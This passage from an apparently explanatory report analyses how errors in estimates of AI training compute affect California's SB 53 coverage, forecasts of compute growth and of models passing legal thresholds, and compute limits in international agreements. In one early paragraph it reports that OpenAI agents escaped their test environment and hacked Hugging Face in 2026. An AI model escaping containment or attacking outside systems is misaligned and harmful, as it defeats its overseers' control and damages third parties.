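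California may also extend some rules to every AI developer. In November 2026 the state published recommendations for independent testing, emergency shutdown powers, and baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If a standard applies to every developer, nobody needs a compute estimate to know who is covered. Sacks's objection about smaller firms would then be stronger, unless the baseline standards were very light.

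Changing a law's compute threshold won't help where another requirement limits what the law covers. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's view that the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That was probably the threshold for harm, since most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require a death, an injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, however much compute was used to train the model.

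California is still deciding which developers to cover, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists this among the decisions that will shape the state's approach for years. The Department of Technology must send its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027. SB 53 directs it to prefer definitions that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training starts. Developers can readily apply a compute threshold that early, but outsiders have difficulty verifying the compute used.

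The department has asked for public comments on all three definitions through a form called *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. It asks people not to submit confidential or proprietary information, which for most leading models includes the training compute.

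## Effects on forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters use estimates of training compute to calculate how fast training runs are growing, how many models will pass a given size, and how much of AI's progress comes from better methods rather than more compute. An error can ruin one of these calculations without affecting another.

### Which errors change a growth rate

To estimate how fast compute is growing, researchers plot each model's compute on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the growth rate. If every estimate is three times too high, every point moves up by the same distance and the slope stays the same. Errors that change over time alter the slope, and therefore the estimated growth rate.

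Suppose compute truly grows 4.4x a year for three years, or about 85x in total, and a forecaster has only the first and last models to go by. If the estimate for the last model is three times too high or too low, the apparent growth becomes

(85 × 3)^(1/3) = 6.3x a year

(85 ÷ 3)^(1/3) = 3.1x a year

Extrapolating these rates for another three years gives 256-fold and 28-fold growth. The same error matters much less when growth is measured over ten years, where it gives a rate of 3.9x or 4.9x a year.

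The calculated growth rate of training compute depends on which of Epoch AI's two figures for GPT-4.5 is used. Compared with GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP two years earlier, the higher figure (2.1 × 10^26) gives growth of 3.2x a year and the lower one (6.4 × 10^25) gives 1.8x.

With hundreds of models in the dataset, one bad estimate hardly changes the fitted growth rate, but a shared error in the estimates for the newest models can. If the models are spread evenly over time and all the estimates for the final year are double the true values, a true growth rate of 4.4x a year appears as 4.5x in a fifteen-year dataset and 6.0x in a three-year one. Such an error is plausible because developers published a lot about older models, whereas Epoch AI had to infer the compute of many recent ones from benchmark scores. In its own test, that method overestimated compute by a factor of 1.4 on average. The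 90% interval on Epoch AI's trend page, 4.3x to 5.2x, is based on the scatter of the points around the trend line, so it wouldn't reveal a shared error of this kind.

An error that doesn't change the estimated growth rate can still make a forecast's dates wrong. At 4.4x a year, compute triples in about nine months, so if every estimate is three times too high, the largest model will reach 10^26 FLOP nine months later than forecast. An older Epoch AI page predicted that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 if growth continued at 4x a year. Starting from Gemini Ultra's estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, compute growing at that rate would reach 10^26 in June 2024. The first known model above that level, Grok 3, came out eight months later. If Gemini Ultra's figure was twice too high, that error alone would account for six of those eight months.

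### From 3.4 months to 5.2

In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than 11x a year. OpenAI first wrote 3.5 months, and the research group AI Impacts still quotes that figure. The analysis covered 15 systems that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and had enough information available to estimate that compute. OpenAI warned that past trends couldn't show how long the growth would last, but thought it a mistake to be confident that it would stop soon.

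OpenAI aimed to get each estimate right to within a factor of 2 or 3. Errors of that size could not have changed the doubling time much. Training compute grew 300,000-fold, or by 18 doublings, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. A threefold error in either system's estimate would add or remove 1.6 doublings, which would change the doubling time between them from 3.3 months to 3.1 or 3.6.

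The counting rule mattered more. OpenAI's ratio implies about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, but Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5 × 10^20, over 200 times less. The lower figure matches the compute for updating the network, which DeepMind did 3.1 million times on 2,048 board positions each:

3.1 million × 2,048 × 1.02 × 10^11 FLOP per position = 6.5 × 10^20

This figure for AlphaGo Zero's training compute seems to leave out the millions of games that the program played to produce its training data. With it, the doubling time from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero is 5.8 months.

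Whether self-play counts also affects how much growth appears to have slowed after 2018. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the largest run had grown by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, when OpenAI's trend implied about ten. GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. But if self-play doesn't count, the largest run before 2018 in Epoch's data is GNMT, Google's translation system from 2016, and GPT-3 used nearly 50 times as much compute as GNMT.

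Some of the fast early growth remains when self-play is left out, since compute doubled every 3.5 months from AlexNet to GNMT. However, OpenAI's figure for GNMT, which is close to Epoch's, includes a guessed factor of about 32 for the larger dataset used to train the version Google deployed. Without that factor, the doubling time is 5.4 months.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 models and found that training compute doubled every 5.6 months between 2010 and 2022. They estimated compute in much the same ways as OpenAI. Their rate was slower because they covered a longer period, not because they added models. For the years that OpenAI had studied, their data give a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a range of 2.8 to 6.2. DeepMind's AlphaGo systems, far larger than anything else of their time, came at the end of OpenAI's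 period, where they had the most effect on the trend line's slope. In the data to 2022, they were nearer the middle and affected the slope less.

The researchers preferred another explanation, that two separate trends had existed since late 2015. In their view, a few companies had begun to train models 100 to 1,000 times larger than the rest, and OpenAI had fitted one line through both groups. Training compute for the large models doubled only every 9.9 months, but this rate is based on 16 models, which the researchers had first sorted by intuition. They warned that the slower growth might be noise.

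| Source | Models | Period | Doubling time | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 prominent systems | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5x |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 98 of all sizes | 2010–2022 | 5.6 months | 4.4x |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale models | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3x |
| Epoch AI | 428 notable models | 2010–2025 | 5.4 months | 4.7x |
| Epoch AI | Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5x |

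In 2024, with roughly three times as many estimates, Epoch AI found growth of 4x to 5x a year in four groups: notable models, frontier models, top language models and the top models of leading companies. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the current figure for frontier language models as 5x, and another Epoch AI page gives its 90% range as 4x to 6x. In a related analysis, Epoch AI got similar slopes from the top 5, 10 or 15 models. The rate therefore doesn't depend much on how one defines the frontier, though all these checks use the same database.

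According to Sevilla and colleagues, Lohn and Musser in 2022 used the early estimate of a 3.4-month doubling time to project future training costs, and concluded that the growth was unsustainable. Over five years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 205,000, while doubling every 5.6 months multiplies it by about 1,700. Projected training costs therefore exceed any given budget much sooner at the 3.4-month rate.

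A misplaced decimal point can cause an even larger error. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, says Epoch AI found that frontier compute grew about 44-fold a year between 2023 and 2026. The site probably miscopied 4.4. Over three years, that mistake turns 85-fold growth into 85,000-fold growth.

### Two forecasts of how many models will pass a threshold

In spring 2025, two groups published forecasts of how many models would exceed the compute thresholds used in law. Both used Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement does not independently confirm either forecast.

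Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, began with the total compute available for AI and divided it among models. They fitted their method to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 and made these assumptions:

- Total AI compute grows 4.1x a year. This is a weighted average of 6.3x, the growth in the database, and 3.4x, an outside forecast based on chips, to which they gave three times as much weight.
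- Training the models that developers release takes 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the next two years.
- The largest model takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute.
- Models in one size class together take about ten times as much compute as those in the class ten times smaller.

They then ran 1,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the compute of the largest training run from investment, chip performance per dollar and training time, which together make it grow 4.6x a year. It then assumed that the number of notable models would rise by 18% a year, and that their compute would be distributed below that of the largest run in the pattern seen since 2010. It also included two scenarios in which investment stalls or booms.

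| By the end of | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 30 (10 to 80) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 80 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges should contain the true number in 90% of cases, while Epoch's run from the result of its conservative scenario to that of its aggressive one. The uncertainty grows quickly for later dates. For the start of 2030, Epoch's scenarios give 61, 235 and 528 models above 10^26.

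Both groups tested their methods on past data. Kumar and Manning's ranges contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but the data they had fitted included those years, so the test was fairly easy to pass. Epoch left the later data out of its fit. Its two-year predictions for 2024 were off by 5 models on average across four thresholds, and its five-year predictions by 8.5.

Each paper lists its limits. Notable models are only a subset of all models, and the gap between the two widens further below the frontier. Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had a compute estimate. Kumar and Manning had about six years of data for some inputs, and note that public estimates of the share of compute going to training in 2024 ranged from 40% to 90%. Epoch counted only new training runs, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one model.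 It also left out the effect of better training methods on the size of future runs, for lack of evidence.

Neither list includes a uniform error in the compute estimates, which would change the counts but not the growth rate. Kumar and Manning's middle forecast for the end of 2026 has 24 models above 10^26 and two above 10^27. If all the estimates behind it are three times too high, only models estimated at more than 3 × 10^26 are really above 10^26. Interpolating between the two counts on a logarithmic scale gives about seven such models.

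Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date. In their middle forecast, it would cover 14 to 16 new models each year. An error that scales every estimate by the same factor doesn't change which models are covered, but an error in the estimate for the largest model alone moves the threshold. Epoch's trend table has five models, including Grok 4, with at least a tenth of Grok 4's compute. If Grok 4's estimate were halved, Grok 3 would become the largest and eight models would meet the threshold.

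### How the forecasts compare with what is known

Epoch AI's trend table, which ends in early September 2025, has 23 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and three above 10^26: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. Three is the low end of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2025. Epoch's middle forecast was ten, which would have required seven more models in under four months. The comparison looks better for 10^25 when made with a separate Epoch list from mid-2025, which also included models without a numerical estimate. That list had 33 entries, already just inside the forecast range of 32 to 64.

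Nobody outside the companies can check the forecasts for the end of 2026, because most of the recent leading models have no training compute estimate. The limited evidence favours the lower half of the forecast ranges for the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. For example, Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models were below that level.

The growth rate is now hard to check for the same reason. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025. If training compute had kept growing 5x a year, the largest run would have reached roughly 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. Either growth has slowed, or a developer has trained a model that large without outsiders learning its size.

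### GPT-5, a smaller run than its predecessor

Each of OpenAI's main GPT models had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, until GPT-5 broke that pattern in August 2025. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI published no compute figure for either model, so Epoch inferred this from what it knew about training methods, costs and competition.

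Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Then reasoning models made post-training much more useful. Epoch roughly estimates that the new techniques could match the old performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, the cost of pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million, so the final run costs about a ninth as much.

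This explains how OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI didn't have time. Post-training a larger model needs more experiments and more high-quality data, and OpenAI was under pressure to release a model because Anthropic's were beating its own at coding and customers had expected a GPT-5 since 2023.

Epoch expected the break to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute about tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining compute after eight months, and any large increase after that would require a bigger total budget. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. Testing this prediction requires compute figures for both models.

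Epoch's trend table doesn't show the break. GPT-5 has no compute estimate, so the fitted line runs through Grok 4 and omits GPT-5. Even with an estimate, a line fitted to the largest models would leave out a small model that performs well. Epoch notes that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. That is growth of under 1.6x a year, whereas 5x a year would have multiplied compute by 56. A forecaster who wants to know how large training runs can get needs the faster rate, but applying it to the best models of that period would have greatly overstated their compute.

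OpenAI's total spending didn't fall when its final training run got smaller. Epoch puts the company's compute for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, so a chart of final training runs would suggest that OpenAI was cutting back in a year when its research budget nearly doubled.

### Dividing progress between compute and methods

Researchers who want to explain why models improve often combine the two causes in one quantity:

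effective compute = training compute × efficiency

Efficiency here means how many times more compute older methods would need to match a model's performance. Researchers seldom measure it directly for commercial models. They estimate effective compute, the amount older methods would need, from the model's performance and divide it by the training compute. Overestimating the training compute therefore makes them underestimate efficiency by the same factor, and vice versa. If a model used a quarter of the compute they assumed, its methods must be four times as efficient as they thought.

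Suppose an older model took 10^25 FLOP to train, and a new one performs as well as a model trained with the old methods on 10^27 FLOP. Effective compute has then grown 100-fold.

| | If the new model took 10^26 FLOP | If it took 2.5 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | 10x | 2.5x |
| Growth in efficiency | 10x | 40x |
| Compute's share of the gain (in logarithms) | 50% | 20% |

If the two models are two years apart, the estimated efficiency gain rises from 3.2x to 6.3x a year. The new model performs the same in both columns, so you can't tell from test scores which column is right.

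Published estimates of the efficiency gain range from 1.8x to 5.3x a year, according to Epoch AI. If training compute grows 5x a year, it accounts for about three-quarters of the progress at the lower estimate and half at the higher one. Its share would be smaller if compute for the best models grew more slowly. Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If compute for the best models grew slowly over that period, better methods must explain most of the acceleration. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic holds a similar view. IT之家 reports him as saying that progress may speed up further as AI does more of the research on methods, even if training runs hardly grow.

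Compute and efficiency are also harder to separate than the formula implies. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements work better in larger runs. In his made-up example, a mixture-of-experts design saves only about a tenth of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. Some of the apparent progress in methods then comes from using them with more compute.

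Davidson also describes how a developer would probably measure the gain. Suppose its 2025 model took 10^25 FLOP and its 2026 model took 3 × 10^25. If the old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, the gain is 10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3x. To remove the effect of scale, the developer can try the new methods at the old size of 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5x. Both tests require a scaling curve for the old methods, which outsiders don't have. They usually have no compute figure for the new model either.

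His interest is in whether AI could improve itself rapidly without more chips, which he calls a software intelligence explosion. In many models of this, the answer depends on a ratio, r:

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, each round of improvement makes the next one faster, and if it is below 1, progress fizzles out. Errors in compute estimates directly affect the numerator of this fraction. Suppose a researcher estimates that efficiency grew 3x a year over two years and gets an r of 0.7. If the newest model actually took a quarter of the assumed compute, efficiency grew 6x a year. Because growth rates here are logarithms, r becomes 0.7 × ln 6 ÷ ln 3, or 1.14. A fourfold error is well within the range of many published estimates, and here it changes the forecast from progress that fizzles out to progress that accelerates.

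### Chip supply as a limit

As Ritchie argues, how much a chip shortage could hold AI back depends on this division. The size of the effect can be estimated from the published growth rates.

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5x a year, according to Epoch AI, down from about 6x in 2023. If training runs grow 5x a year, their share of the world's chips must therefore roughly double every year. That can continue for a while, because a lot of the world's AI compute still goes to users other than the leading companies. Epoch AI expects that these companies may capture a much larger share within a few years, after which growth in their compute would depend on total chip production.

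If growth in training compute fell from 5x to 2.5x a year, effective compute would double one fewer time each year. With efficiency gains of 1.8x a year, its growth would slow from 3.2 doublings a year to 2.2, or by about a third. With gains of 5.3x, it would slow from 4.7 to 3.7, or by about a fifth. A forecaster who overestimates recent models' compute will therefore underestimate efficiency gains and expect too sharp a slowdown.

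The calculation leaves out the chips that researchers need to test better methods, some of which help only at large scale. A chip shortage would therefore also slow the search for more efficient methods, but the published figures don't show by how much.

### Compute limits in an agreement

The same uncertainty affects agreements that would restrict AI by controlling computing clusters. Suppose governments decide that a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP and that they must find any cluster able to train one within 90 days. In BF16 at 40% utilisation, that requires

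10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400) = 32,500 H100s

If the models behind the limit really took a quarter of the estimated compute, inspectors would need to find clusters as small as 8,100 chips. Better training methods would lower that number every year. After three years, about 1,400 chips would be enough to match those models if efficiency improved by 1.8x a year, and about 55 if it improved by 5.3x. A secret project could also use fewer chips and train for longer.

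Sharing research makes the efficiency estimate more important. Plan A, which backslashN discussed, combines sharing with monitoring. If the necessary cluster is much smaller than its planners think, developers would be sharing their methods with unmonitored groups.

### Measuring totals instead of single runs

Forecasters and governments may not need to know the compute used to train every model, because developers' total computing capacity is easier to estimate from outside. Chips and data centres leave evidence in sales records, power contracts and satellite images, while a training run leaves almost none outside the company. Epoch AI estimates the total capacity used by five leading developers from financial filings, analysts' estimates, the developers' statements about power and its own study of large data centres. Researchers can check several of these sources against each other, which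 they can rarely do for a single training run.

Totals work fairly well for questions about chip supply, and they can also show that a forecast assumes more computing than exists. For its 2025 projection, Epoch AI calculated the electricity that all the predicted models would need in 2030, found it too high, and cut the assumed investment in the largest cluster from about $300 billion to $200 billion.

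Computing capacity gives only an upper limit on the compute used to train a particular model. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilisation in BF16, it could perform 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, the size of run that the 5x trend predicts for the end of 2026. It could instead perform fifty runs of 10^26 FLOP, or serve users all year. Attributing capacity to a developer is also harder than counting it, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use.

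An agreement could avoid part of this problem by covering all of a company's computing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. He argues that almost any limit on AI research needs such a system, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. Auditors who can see every declared cluster don't have to guess in advance how large a dangerous training run will be. They still have to find undeclared clusters, and the minimum size worth looking for depends on how efficient training has become.
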